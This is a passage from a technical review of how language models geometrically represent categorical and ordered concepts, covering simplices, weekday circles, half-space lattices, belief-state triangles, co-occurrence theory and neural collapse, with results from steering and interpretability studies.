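The exception was a group of six directions that seems to track grammatical person, an unordered concept, with corners for third-person, first-person and second-person text. The second-person corner was barely usable because the judge could hardly recognise second-person text even without steering (its accuracy was 0.069). Steering had a measurable effect only between the third-person and first-person corners, with accuracies of 0.667 and 0.429 in the two directions. These two corners form a line segment, which a binary contrast would also have.

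Results were worse for the inside of this triangle. Near the corners, a text's position in the triangle predicted next-token probabilities somewhat better than the best single direction, with an average R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.269 against 0.217. Away from the corners, position explained none of the variation, with an R² of −0.003 against 0.093 for the single direction. The steering score also counts only matches with the target corner, so it doesn't measure whether the third value stayed the same.

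### Along the shape and across it

For ordered concepts, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared moves along a shape with moves that leave it, which Levinson's experiment did not do. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, they asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the activation with a series of 50 points between two answers, either along the curve or along a straight line.

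Along the curve, the probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday and so on. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and in some tasks, near the midpoint, unrelated words became more probable than any of the concept's values. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the model's output strayed from the outputs it produces without intervention, added up over the path, so a lower total means more natural output.

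| Concept | Along the curve | Along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also worked backwards from the output, searching for activations that would make it pass naturally from one answer to another. These activations bent in the same way as the fitted curve. For weekdays, the curve fit them with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a continuous quantity, where steering along a straight line pushed the next-token predictions away from the target distribution.

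This is good evidence that a late layer's shape matters for behaviour, and the method would also work for unordered categories, though the prediction would be different. On a simplex, the straight line between two corners is an edge and so part of the shape. Moving along it from mammals to birds should therefore shift the outputs from mammal words to bird words without passing through a third class. If fish words became much more likely halfway, the three classes would lie closer to a line with fish in the middle, as small, medium and large would. A path that bulged out of the triangle's plane could serve as the off-shape comparison.

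Languages would make a good first case, because they have no natural order and their effect on the output is easy to recognise. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) already steers between languages by adding a multiple of a single direction at each layer, with the step size taken from the average difference between the source and target languages. It also tests the effect of removing that direction and compares the steering with random vectors of the same length, which is the right control for the size of the change. But a single direction gives each language one number and so puts the languages in an order, while a simplex of English, French and Russian needs a plane. The most informative measurement would be what happens to Russian when steering from English to French.

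Some evidence supports treating corners as places rather than directions. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides a model's activations into regions and steers using a region's centre. A language model rated the resulting text for fluency and for how well it matched the target concept, and in most settings the centres did better than directions from sparse autoencoders or from differences between averages. The ratings did not measure whether steering also changed neighbouring concepts.

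Any such experiment would have to account for context, which drops out of the arithmetic at the last layer but not inside the network. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in five others, such as one about a word's sensory properties, and recorded how each word's activation moved. The words did not move in a common direction, and the main axis explained between 7% and 15% of the variation across models and depths. Concrete words moved in more consistent directions than abstract ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less.

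Hu and colleagues did not steer the models, but they conclude that a single steering vector is a useful approximation that discards meaningful structure. The mammal corner of a polytope may therefore have different positions in an encyclopedia entry and a children's story. An experimenter would need to estimate the corners in the kind of text being steered, then check whether the same step works in another kind.

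## Inner layers: simplices, circles and half-spaces

Park and colleagues leave the inner layers as an open question. Their construction relies on the softmax and a whitened vocabulary, and neither is available in those layers, where a word has no single vector because its activation depends on the surrounding text. Researchers can still test the half of the proposal about simplices there, because whether points form a simplex doesn't depend on the choice of inner product, whereas whether directions are at right angles does.

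### Categories of named things

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, by Masaki Sakata and colleagues, extends the study of categories to middle layers and to names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", which the final-layer method leaves out. Sakata and colleagues built hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, in which every entry has exactly one parent. For example, Osaka belongs to Japan, Japan to Eastern Asia, and Eastern Asia to Asia. They kept only entries whose parent the model could pick in a multiple-choice question. For Llama 3.1 8B, this left 25,037 of 27,971 places at the lowest level and 1,959 of 4,464 research topics.

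Their method, linear hierarchical encoding, finds a direction for each parent in four steps:

1. Record the child's activation in a middle layer, at the last token of its name. By that token the model has read all of "Babe Ruth".
2. Record the parent's activation in a later layer, averaged over the parent's tokens.
3. Approximate the computation between the two layers by a linear formula, o ≈ Ws + b, where s is the child's activation and o the parent's. The matrix W is an average, over eight examples, of the rates at which each entry of o changes with each entry of s.
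4. Run the formula backwards from the parent, keeping only the strongest directions of W, then average over the examples and scale the result to length 1.

The result for Japan is a direction in the middle layer that represents "part of Japan". Each domain and each level of the hierarchy has its own formula. The formula runs from layer 12 to layer 21 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 12 to 15 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B, from 20 to 27 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, and from 25 to 28 of 40 in Qwen3 14B.

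Sakata and colleagues fitted the formulas on some branches of a hierarchy, such as Europe, Oceania and the Americas, and tested them on others, such as Asia and Africa. Their first score, accuracy, is the share of children whose activation has its largest inner product with the right parent's direction. The second score comes from an intervention. For the prompt "Paris is part of", at every layer they subtracted the France direction from the activation at "Paris" and added the Germany direction, and they counted a success if "Germany" became more probable than "France". The table compares their directions with simple averages of the children's activations in Llama 3.1 8B.

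| Domain | Accuracy, averages | Accuracy, linear encoding | Successful edits, averages | Successful edits, linear encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| places | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| research topics | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| people | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| organisations | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| organisms | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

At the last layer, Park and colleagues' estimated corners are close to averages of the member words. In the middle layers, averages sort the child concepts moderately well but rarely steer the model, except for places. The better directions also fail in some cases. An edit turned Hank Aaron from a baseball player into a soccer player, but LeBron James stayed a basketball player when the target was tennis. The directions correctly put "dolphin" under Cetacea, but then put it under fish.

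Reading a category from an activation was also easier than changing it by editing the activation. On examples that all four models answered correctly, accuracy in reading the categories of organisms was 90% in Llama 3.2 3B and 80% in Qwen3 14B, but edits succeeded only 65% of the time in Llama and 12% in Qwen. Directions from one domain often classified the entries of another fairly well, but for some pairs of domains, edits with those directions almost never worked.

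This is the best evidence so far that the values of a natural category have their own vectors inside the network, and that the difference between two of them, the inner-layer counterpart of v_bird − v_mammal, changes what the model predicts. It doesn't establish a simplex, because step 4 discards the vectors' lengths, which are needed to locate the corners. Vectors of length 1 all lie on a sphere, so each is a corner of their convex hull even when the hull is flat. The accuracy score therefore can't distinguish a simplex from a flat polygon. The edit score doesn't measure how the model's prediction of Italy changed when Paris was moved from France to Germany.

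The method could even make a simplex impossible to detect. For Llama 3.1 8B, step 4 keeps 160 directions, so all the country vectors lie in a 160-dimensional space, but a simplex of the 168 countries and territories in the filtered data would need 167 dimensions. Sakata and colleagues found that both scores peak when they keep roughly 150 to 250 directions, but that range applies to a whole formula, not to the shape of any one category.

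They also compared the overall layout of the five hierarchies by growing a ball around every point and recording when clusters merged and loops formed. By this measure, the hierarchies were closer to one another (average distance 1.88) than to nouns sampled from ordinary text (4.87). The comparison is uneven because the noun points were raw activations, while the hierarchy points had already passed through the fitted formulas.

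### Angles and contexts inside the network

Even without an accepted inner product, researchers can test whether steering one concept changes others. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, did so with 32 contrasts such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. They built a direction for each contrast from ten pairs of antonyms, at layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B. If the directions were perpendicular, the three main axes of variation would account for about 9% of their variance. The actual share was more than 45% in the small model and more than 33% in the large one.

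Kozlowski and Boutyline added the direction for one contrast to the activation at a word such as "piano" and asked the model to choose between the two ends of another contrast. The further the two directions were from perpendicular, the more the answer shifted. Pushing a word towards "beautiful", for example, could make the model more likely to call it soft.

Beauty and softness can vary independently, since a cut diamond is both beautiful and hard, so under Park and colleagues' definition a proper vector for one shouldn't affect the other. Either the antonym directions mix several concepts, or the later layers infer softness from beauty. The second explanation has some support, because the angles between the directions followed the correlations in a survey of 1,750 Americans who rated the same words. Either way, we can't assume that the separation at the last layer also holds halfway through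 the network.

A further difficulty is that context can change the triangle's shape. In the work on shifting word activations described in the last section, Hu and colleagues recorded activations in 23 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, at a quarter, a half and three quarters of their depth. One of their prompts explicitly mentions categories: "Thinking of the conceptual category of", followed by the word. Suppose this prompt moves the average mammal word by p and the average bird word by q. The step from the mammal corner to the bird corner then changes by q − p. If all three corners move by the same vector, the triangle shifts without changing shape. If p and q differ, its sides change, and a corner measured under one prompt is in the wrong place under another.

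Hu and colleagues found no common shift across their vocabulary, which suggests that p and q often differ. The pattern of shifts was similar in different models. Using only the similarities between word shifts in Qwen2.5-7B, they predicted how held-out words would move in Llama 3.1 8B better than they could with shuffled similarities. But they compared models given the same prompt, so the results don't show whether mammals, birds and fish keep their relative positions when the prompt changes. They did not sort their words into categories or estimate corners, and they deliberately avoided claims that depend on the softmax. Their results limit the simplex proposal but don't contradict it, since an inner-layer corner may hold for only one kind of context.

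### Days of the week on a circle

The best-known alternative to the simplex is a circle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the days of the week and the months each lie on a circle in calendar order. They grouped similar sparse autoencoder directions into clusters and looked at the activations each cluster could rebuild. In GPT-2, the clusters for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of 1,000 on their measure of how hard a feature is to split into simpler ones. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

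Seven points on a circle are the corners of a flat heptagon, which spans two dimensions, whereas a simplex with seven corners spans six. The plots alone can't decide between them, though, because they show only two dimensions at a time. Number the days from 0 to 6, let θ = 2πj/7 for day j, and put the day at

(a cos θ, a sin θ, b cos 2θ, b sin 2θ, c cos 3θ, c sin 3θ).

Over a week, the first pair of entries goes round a circle of radius a once, the second pair goes round a circle of radius b twice, and the third pair goes round a circle of radius c three times. If a, b and c are all nonzero, the seven points are affinely independent and form a simplex. If the three radii are also equal, all the days are the same distance apart. If b and c are zero, the points form a flat heptagon. If b and c are a tenth of a, the points still form a simplex, but the first circle holds 98% of the variance,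 and a plot of it shows the seven days evenly spaced around a circle.

To test whether the model needs the other four dimensions, Engels and colleagues used questions such as "Two days from Monday is", covering all 49 combinations of a day and a number from one to seven. They also used the 144 corresponding questions about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the day questions and 143 of the month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, although it also has the circles.

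For each layer they fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's name to a point on a circle. They then moved the point, for example from Monday to Friday, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the questions. This would have removed any information about the day that the model used in other dimensions. In the early layers the edit changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about Friday. The edit stopped working in later layers because by layers 15 to 17 the model has copied the day to the end of the prompt.

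The plane that the autoencoder found in Mistral 7B, without being trained to look for circles, worked nearly as well as the fitted plane. At layer 8 it changed the logits by −2.01 on average, compared with −2.58 for the fitted plane, where negative values mean a shift toward the new answer. When Engels and colleagues reused both layer 8 planes at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32, while the fitted plane gave about zero.

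Under the simplex account, exchanging any of seven values for any other takes at least six dimensions, and here two were enough. The circle therefore describes days and months better than the simplex does in this task. But days and months have a cyclic order, while mammals, birds and fish do not, so the result doesn't carry over to unordered categories.

Engels and colleagues also classify simplices differently from Park and colleagues. They call a feature reducible if, after a rotation, it splits into parts that are either independent or never active together. Their example of the second case is a simplex with a separate axis for each breed of dog. With six equally common breeds, five sixths of the points are at zero along any one breed's axis. By this definition, the breeds are six mutually exclusive one-dimensional features rather than a single shape. A search for irreducible features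 is designed to rank such a simplex low, so the search's failure to find simplices is little evidence that models lack them.

### Seven states or a ring

Later work has narrowed the claim about days. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites a 2026 finding by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues that a model can hold a cyclic concept on a circle without using that circle to calculate. Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the stretches between neighbouring days mean anything. Engels and colleagues had already found that the activations cluster at the seven corners with nothing between them, but that "very early on Monday" sits slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. They took these shifts as a sign that the circle represents time continuously.

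Gupta and colleagues moved the activation at a day's name around a fitted ring at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B and measured the effect on layer 28 and the output. The response barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days, so it rose in steps. They also measured how strongly layer 28 reacts to a tiny change at layer 2, at points on, inside and outside the ring. The reaction was weakest along seven spokes running out from the centre, one through each day. This pattern weakened but did not disappear when they removed the logits of weekday names from the calculation, so those logits explain only part of it.

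Moving the activation at layer 28 instead gave a smoother response. This qualifies the result of Wurgaft and colleagues, who steered along a curve through the days of the week at that layer and saw probability pass gradually from one day to the next. Close to the output, a smooth change in the activation gives a fairly smooth change in the logits, whatever the earlier layers did.

Time of day did not lie along the weekday ring. In sentences such as "It was 9 pm on Monday", 99.8% of the variation due to the hour lay outside the weekday plane. The hour shifted the day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as a phrase like "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same size off the ring, in the direction that separates early from late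 hours, changed it by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues then tested uncertainty with prompts ranging from "Always on Monday, never on Wednesday" to "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Wednesday". This experiment is the most relevant to polytopes because it tests what a point between two corners means. On a regular heptagon, the accounts predict different positions for the evenly balanced prompt.

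| Account | Direction from the centre | Distance from the centre, where the committed prompt is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| the point moves along the ring | towards Tuesday | 1 |
| the point moves along the straight line between the two days | towards Tuesday | 0.62 |
| the point stays with one day, more weakly | towards Monday or Wednesday | less than 1 |
| measured | close to Monday's or Wednesday's spoke | 0.77 |

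The activations formed two groups, one on each day's spoke, and both moved inwards as the prompt became more balanced. Averaging over both groups would have given a point between the days, so a study that estimates interior points by averaging could mistake two separate groups for a mixture.

The effect of context has also been tested on the weekdays, though not on the larger vocabulary. Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 short excerpts of web text that end in a weekday. Activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius. They then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven activations, which removes any shift that all the days share. The scatter fell to 0.23. So the text before a weekday mostly moves all seven days together and keeps their arrangement, even though words across the whole vocabulary move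 in many directions. If classes such as mammals and birds behave in the same way, one could compare their corners across contexts after subtracting a common shift. Nobody in these studies has tried this.

These results make the weekdays look less like a continuous circle and more like a flat polytope with seven corners. But one can generalise only so far from the weekdays because, as Gupta and colleagues point out, a concept with seven discrete values is especially likely to behave discretely. They leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work. They add that researchers don't yet know why these insensitive regions arise, so low sensitivity is only suggestive evidence of separate states.

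### Triangles of belief

Small transformers provide the clearest case of a simplex inside a network, but the simplex there has a different meaning. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues trained transformers on text from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves randomly between a few states and emits a token at each step. An observer sees only the tokens, so it can at best track the probability of each state.

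Suppose a process has three states, A, B and C. Each state emits its own letter 80% of the time and each of the other two letters 10% of the time. After each letter, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to one of the other two at random. An observer who starts with equal probabilities for the three states and sees "a" should update them to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the next letter is "b", the probabilities that A, B and C emitted it become about 0.38, 0.56 and 0.07. Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Every possible text gives a point, and for some processes the points form a fractal.

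Shai and colleagues worked out the triangle of beliefs for such a process, called Mess3, and looked for it in the residual stream, the running activation that each layer reads and adds to. A linear projection of the activations at the end of the network onto two dimensions closely reproduced the predicted fractal. The match was closer when prediction error was lower. This is a harder test than the triangle plots of animal words, because the fractal predicts where thousands of texts should fall inside the triangle.

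The two kinds of simplex share only their number of dimensions, k − 1 for k alternatives. In a belief simplex, the position of a text's activation is a probability distribution over hidden states. In Park and colleagues' polytope, the corners come from lists of words, and a context vector can lie far outside the polytope. The 2024 result supports the idea that a network can use a separate dimension for each extra alternative, but it doesn't show how a large model arranges mammals, birds and fish.

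Evidence from large models is more limited. Levinson's steering results in Gemma-2-9B were weak, and the weekday results also offer little support. A flat heptagon cannot represent every distribution over the seven days, because an even split between Monday and Wednesday lies on the same line from the center as weak confidence in Tuesday. Only a simplex gives every distribution its own point. The model could still represent its uncertainty in dimensions outside the weekday plane, which Gupta and colleagues did not search.

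### Regions instead of corners

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, by Bo Xiong of Stanford University, represents concepts as regions instead of corners. Park and colleagues define "bird" by the words that name birds, while Xiong uses attributes that birds share, such as having feathers and laying eggs. Each attribute has a direction d and a threshold τ, and a word with vector v has the attribute if v·d ≥ τ. The words that meet this condition lie in a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A concept is the region where the half-spaces of all its attributes overlap. "Eagle" adds the attribute "can hunt", so its region lies inside the region for "bird". This nesting represents the hierarchy, instead of a right angle.

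The half-space model is a much weaker claim than Theorem 4. For every attribute the theorem covers, non-members score 0 and members score b, so any threshold between the two gives a correct half-space. But the half-space model can hold when the theorem fails. If mammal words scored anywhere from 2 to 9 and all other words from −3 to 1, a threshold of 1.5 would separate them perfectly, but the scores would be far from the two values the theorem requires. The half-space model has no particular point that represents "mammal", so it has no corners and no simplex.

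Xiong represented each WordNet concept by the model's last hidden state, averaged over the tokens of a name and then over its synonyms, such as "German shepherd" and "alsatian". This covers names of several tokens but isn't evidence about inner layers. GPT-4o listed the attributes and marked which concepts have them. The half-spaces recovered these marks with the following F1 scores.

| Model | Animals | Food | Events | Cognition |
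|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 82.5 | 80.1 | 71.5 | 75.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 83.2 | 80.0 | 71.4 | 75.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.8 | 78.2 | 69.7 | 74.1 |

Random directions scored between 45 and 50. Scores were higher for concrete domains than for abstract ones, but as the LLaMA-3 models grew from 3 to 70 billion parameters, they improved a little on the concrete domains and much more on the abstract ones. Judging which concept contains another was harder, and in Mistral-7B the fitted directions scored lower than plain averages for plants (57.1 against 60.5). A single language model assigned the marks, so part of the agreement may reflect tendencies that language models share.

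Xiong then combines concepts. The "meet" of two concepts should be what falls under both, and the "join" the narrowest concept that covers both. For 200 pairs in each domain, the method ranked WordNet's answers higher than averaging did. The joins he lists are plausible, such as "predator" and "canine" for dog and wolf, but the meets are not. The meet of horse and zebra is listed as "horse", "pony", "stallion" and other kinds of horse, and the list for eagle and falcon includes "hawk" and "osprey", which are neither eagles nor falcons.

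The scoring rule probably contributes to this. A meet must, by definition, satisfy the attributes of both concepts, but the score takes the smaller of the two values for each attribute. This keeps only the attributes the concepts share, which describes a join. The evidence for single half-spaces is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the lattice built from them.

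## Training: why such a geometry would arise

Training adjusts a language model's vectors only to raise the probability of the words that actually come next. Nobody builds in a corner for "mammal", so an explanation of the polytope has to show why this training would gather mammal words around one point. The existing accounts start from different assumptions and disagree most about the lengths of the triangle's sides.

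### What the steering argument leaves open

Park and colleagues assume that some vector can raise the probability of "animal" without changing the relative odds among animals, and they derive the lengths and the polytope from that assumption. They say they do not try to justify why such vectors exist, only to understand their structure if they do. To explain why they might exist, they cite Yibo Jiang and colleagues, who in 2024 traced linear representations to the implicit bias of gradient descent, its tendency to settle on particular solutions among many that fit the data equally well.

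The functional account therefore predicts little about any one triangle. It implies that the corners for {mammal, bird, fish} are affinely independent, as are those for any other values with no words in common. It doesn't predict which sides are longer or when in training the triangle should appear. The training loss also doesn't directly reward separate steering, which lowers the loss only if it helps the model predict the training texts, for example if some contexts make all animal words more likely and others make only some of them more likely.

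### Words that occur together

Nava and Wyart start from the text instead. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j appear near each other, and P_i and P_j their separate frequencies. They define

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i·P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i·P_j).

M_ij is 0 if two words appear together exactly as often as chance would predict, 1 if they appear together three times as often, and −2 if they never do. Dhruva Karkada and colleagues had shown that word2vec, a 2013 method that learns one vector per word from its neighbours in text, approximately fits the inner products of its vectors to these numbers. M therefore determines the geometry of the vectors, as far as the number of dimensions allows.

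Nava and Wyart also assume that M depends only on the number of steps between two words in the WordNet tree, and that it is positive and shrinks with distance. They checked both assumptions on English Wikipedia, counting pairs of words up to 16 positions apart and sampling 5,000 word pairs at each tree distance from 0 to 6. The average value of M fell roughly exponentially, as f(d) = 1.967·e^(−1.235d), which gives 0.57 for parent and child and 0.17 for siblings. The main derivation ignores the fluctuations of individual pairs around these averages.

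The derivation uses the symmetry of the tree. Suppose "organism" has the children "plant" and "animal", "plant" has "flower" and "tree", and "animal" has "bird" and "fish". Swapping the whole plant and animal branches leaves the table of distances unchanged, and therefore the table of inner products too. Nava and Wyart prove that each principal component, or main axis of variation, then either has the same value for all words at the same level, or contrasts the branches below a single node and is zero everywhere else.

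They also prove an order. The largest axis gives every word the same sign, and the leading contrast at a higher node is at least as large as the leading contrast at a lower one. A contrast at "animal" has only "bird" and "fish" to work with, whereas a contrast at "organism" sets three related words against three others, and related words reinforce one another. The fitted curve gives these sizes for the seven-word tree:

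| Axis | What it separates | Size (eigenvalue) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing, since all seven words have the same sign | 3.47 |
| 2 | plant, flower and tree from animal, bird and fish | 2.71 |
| 3 and 4 | flower from tree, and bird from fish | 1.80 each |
| 5 | "organism" from the four most specific words | 1.73 |

The theory also covers categorical concepts. In an appendix, Nava and Wyart extend the proof to symmetric trees with more children per node, where the contrasts among k siblings occupy k − 1 equally large axes. They don't discuss simplices, but their result implies that the siblings' vectors form a regular simplex. Any two siblings are two steps apart, so the squared distance between their vectors is 2(f(0) − f(2)) = 3.60 for every pair. If mammal, bird and fish are siblings, their vectors form an equilateral triangle, because each pair of words appears together equally often in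 the idealised text.

Half of hierarchical orthogonality also follows automatically. "Animal" has the same inner product, 0.57, with "bird" and with "fish", so it is perpendicular to the difference between them. The other half fails for the word vectors themselves, because the inner product of "animal" with "bird" minus "animal" is 0.57 − 1.97 = −1.40, a cosine of about −0.6.

Vectors fitted to word lists gave better results. Nava and Wyart built artificial vectors from the fitted curve alone and applied Park and colleagues' estimator to them, using an independent 70% sample of each list. The cosines between parents and child-minus-parent differences clustered near zero, as they do in Gemma, though with more scatter. They weren't exactly zero, even without noise in the co-occurrence model. The controls showed that this diagnostic mainly detects a component that the words of a synset share.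 The experiment therefore shows that co-occurrence is enough to produce such a component, but not that Gemma acquired it that way.

The larger test compared the predicted axes with measured ones. Nava and Wyart kept 11,735 nouns, used word2vec vectors with 2,048 entries to match Gemma-2B, and drew binary trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each of 21 root concepts. For each tree, they measured what fraction of the space spanned by the k largest predicted axes was also spanned by the k largest measured axes. The fraction expected by chance is k/15. Word2vec and Gemma's unembedding vectors both did clearly better than vectors shuffled across the vocabulary, and better than the same 15 vectors shuffled within the tree. With seven-word trees, which allowed 144 roots, most roots still beat the stricter within-tree baseline. Activations from the middle layers of Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B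 also passed, but much more weakly.

These tests are weaker evidence for the cause than for the layout. Nava and Wyart compared Gemma with a prediction that contains only WordNet distances and one fitted curve, so any account that places related words close together would do well. Each node in the sampled trees also had only two children, which form a segment rather than a triangle. A sharper test would hold WordNet distance fixed and check whether pairs that co-occur more often in text also have larger inner products in Gemma.

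Nava and Wyart take these results as support for their view that concept directions need not be exactly orthogonal. They also write that the organisation may be useful for function "but is not driven by it", which goes further than their evidence. Their theory applies to word2vec, and they acknowledge that extending it to transformer training remains a challenge. The two accounts are also compatible, since word statistics could explain why vectors that support steering exist.

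The co-occurrence theory also covers other shapes. Nava and Wyart point to related work in which words that differ in a continuous attribute, such as the season of a month, form a circle. The same mechanism would then give a ring for months and a simplex for animal classes, depending on which words occur together. The theory may not explain representations deeper in the network, though. Hu and colleagues report that the similarity between different models' arrangements of concepts cannot be reduced to co-occurrence statistics, and that it collapses when they scramble the context.

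### Neural collapse

A regular simplex also appears in classifiers, for a reason unrelated to what the labels mean. In 2020 Vardan Papyan, X.Y. Han and David Donoho described neural collapse, which happens when an image classifier keeps training after it has fitted its training labels. In the last layer, the vectors of all images with the same label converge on one point. The points for the K labels spread out until every pair is equally far apart, at the corners of a regular simplex centred on the origin. The cosine between any two corners is −1/(K − 1), which is −0.5 for three labels and about −0.11 for ten.

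In such a classifier, "car" is as far from "truck" as from "dog". The loss treats all wrong labels alike, and if each label has the same number of examples, nothing favours one pair of labels over another. Theorists get the same result in a simplified model where the last-layer vector of each training example can take any value, which leaves out any similarity between the inputs.

A language model's labels are next tokens, so the corners of the collapsed shape would be tokens, not categories such as mammals. "Dog" would be as far from "cat" as from "sandwich". A held-out mammal would score about zero on the mammal vector, as it does after shuffling, so the held-out scores in Gemma rule out complete collapse. Gemma-2B also has too few dimensions for it, since 256,000 equally spaced tokens would need 255,999 and the model has 2,048.

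Language differs from image labelling in another way, because several words can follow the same context. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) worked out what replaces the regular simplex in that case, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, used the result to explain where concepts come from. The construction has four steps:

1. Make a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, and write 1 where the word follows the context somewhere in the training text and 0 elsewhere.
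2. Subtract from each column its average.
3. Split the table into a sum of patterns by singular value decomposition. Each pattern pairs a profile over words with a profile over contexts and has a strength, its singular value.
4. Read off the word vectors as the word profiles, each multiplied by the square root of its strength, and the context vectors likewise from the context profiles.

In the limit of training, the geometry depends only on whether a word ever follows a context, not on how often. The 2024 proof assumes that the vectors have at least as many entries as the vocabulary has words and that training runs to its limit. The centred table is a stand-in for the exact limit, and its use is proven in symmetric cases and supported by experiments in others.

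A vocabulary of six words shows how a category emerges. Let the words be "dog", "cat", "robin", "eagle", "trout" and "shark". Each word has one context that only it can follow, and each class has c contexts that either of its two words can follow, such as "The bird on the roof was a". The four steps then give these distances between word vectors:

| Shared contexts per class (c) | "dog" to "cat" | "dog" to "robin" |
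|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 2.36 |

With no shared contexts, all six words are equally far apart, which is neural collapse. With shared contexts, the words form three pairs, one per class, and the three class averages form an equilateral triangle that grows with c. This geometry depends on how often words fit the same contexts, whereas Nava and Wyart's theory uses how often words appear near each other. For example, "dog" and "leash" often appear near each other but rarely fit the same gap, while "dog" and "cat" fit many of the same gaps.

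Zhao and Thrampoulidis also predict the order of learning. For a simplified squared loss, they show that a pattern of strength σ appears abruptly at a time proportional to 1/σ. In the six-word example with c = 10, the class contrasts have strength 4.6 and the contrasts within a class have strength 1, so separating "dog" from "cat" takes about 4.6 times as long as separating the classes. They saw the same order in a two-layer transformer trained with the ordinary loss on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". It distinguished animals from plants by epoch 20 and learned finer classes such as "lives in water" between epochs 40 and 200.

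Their evidence on natural text is more illustrative. They computed the patterns directly from two collections, children's stories and Wikipedia text, using 1,000 words and 10,000 short contexts from each. Most single patterns had no clear meaning, but words with the same combination of signs on the first five to seven patterns formed recognisable groups, including past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers. They found similar groups in GPT-2's word vectors. They present the groups as word clouds, without a shuffled control, and the groups from the two small collections are mostly grammatical. GPT-2, like Gemma, also has far fewer dimensions than tokens, a case the proof doesn't cover.

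### A shape that passes through meaning

Longer contexts are less likely to recur, and a passage of several hundred words almost never occurs twice. Most of a modern model's training examples therefore have a single observed next word, and theory predicts collapse in that case. To find out how meaning survives this, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small transformers on artificial languages whose hidden categories they knew.

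The simplest language had 800 inputs. Each consisted of a unique number, a shade such as "dark red" and a variant of a shape such as "small circle", and the model had to output one of eight labels, such as "red circle". The loss does not take into account that "red circle" and "red square" share a color. Zhao and colleagues computed the inner products between the final-layer vectors of all inputs and correlated them with two ideal tables. One table gave the number of attributes each pair of inputs shared (2, 1 or 0), and the other gave only whether the two inputs had the same label.

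Early in training, around epoch 30, the vectors matched the table of shared attributes, with a correlation close to 1 in some models. By epoch 10,000 that match had weakened, and the vectors had moved towards the label table. The largest models showed both phases most clearly, so a shortage of dimensions did not cause the early phase.

In the ideal early arrangement, the step from "blue circle" to "red circle" is the same as the step from "blue square" to "red square". The eight labels are then the corners of a four-dimensional prism, which combines a segment for colour with a tetrahedron for the four shapes. The collapsed arrangement is a seven-dimensional regular simplex with eight corners. This simplex replaces the prism, whose structure reflected colour and shape, so finding a simplex in a trained model is not by itself evidence that the model has learned the categories.

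The pattern recurred in two richer languages, though less completely. The first had 10,000 simple sentences in which the subject and verb classes determined the object class, and some verb classes were far more common than others. In this language, the vectors lost their early structure but did not settle into a clean final one. The second language had nested phrases, and models with 8 or 16 dimensions kept more of the early arrangement than wider models did.

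Zhao and colleagues also reproduced the two phases in a model with no attention that adds up word vectors and scales the sum to length 1. Under assumptions about the starting point, they proved that its first training step favours shared attributes and that its best final solution is the collapsed one. Without the scaling, the model kept the arrangement by attributes.

A large language model sees most of its training text only once, whereas these transformers saw the same inputs thousands of times. It also has far fewer dimensions than tokens. Both facts suggest that Gemma's training stopped in something like the early phase, but Zhao and colleagues do not settle how their results apply to fresh data. They also suggest that the short, often repeated contexts at the start of each text may cause the categories to begin forming.

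### Packing features into too few dimensions

Polytopes appeared earlier in networks that were not trained on text. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. The features varied independently, and each was usually zero. When they were sparse enough, the network stored more features than it had dimensions, and the feature vectors formed the corners of regular shapes such as triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons.

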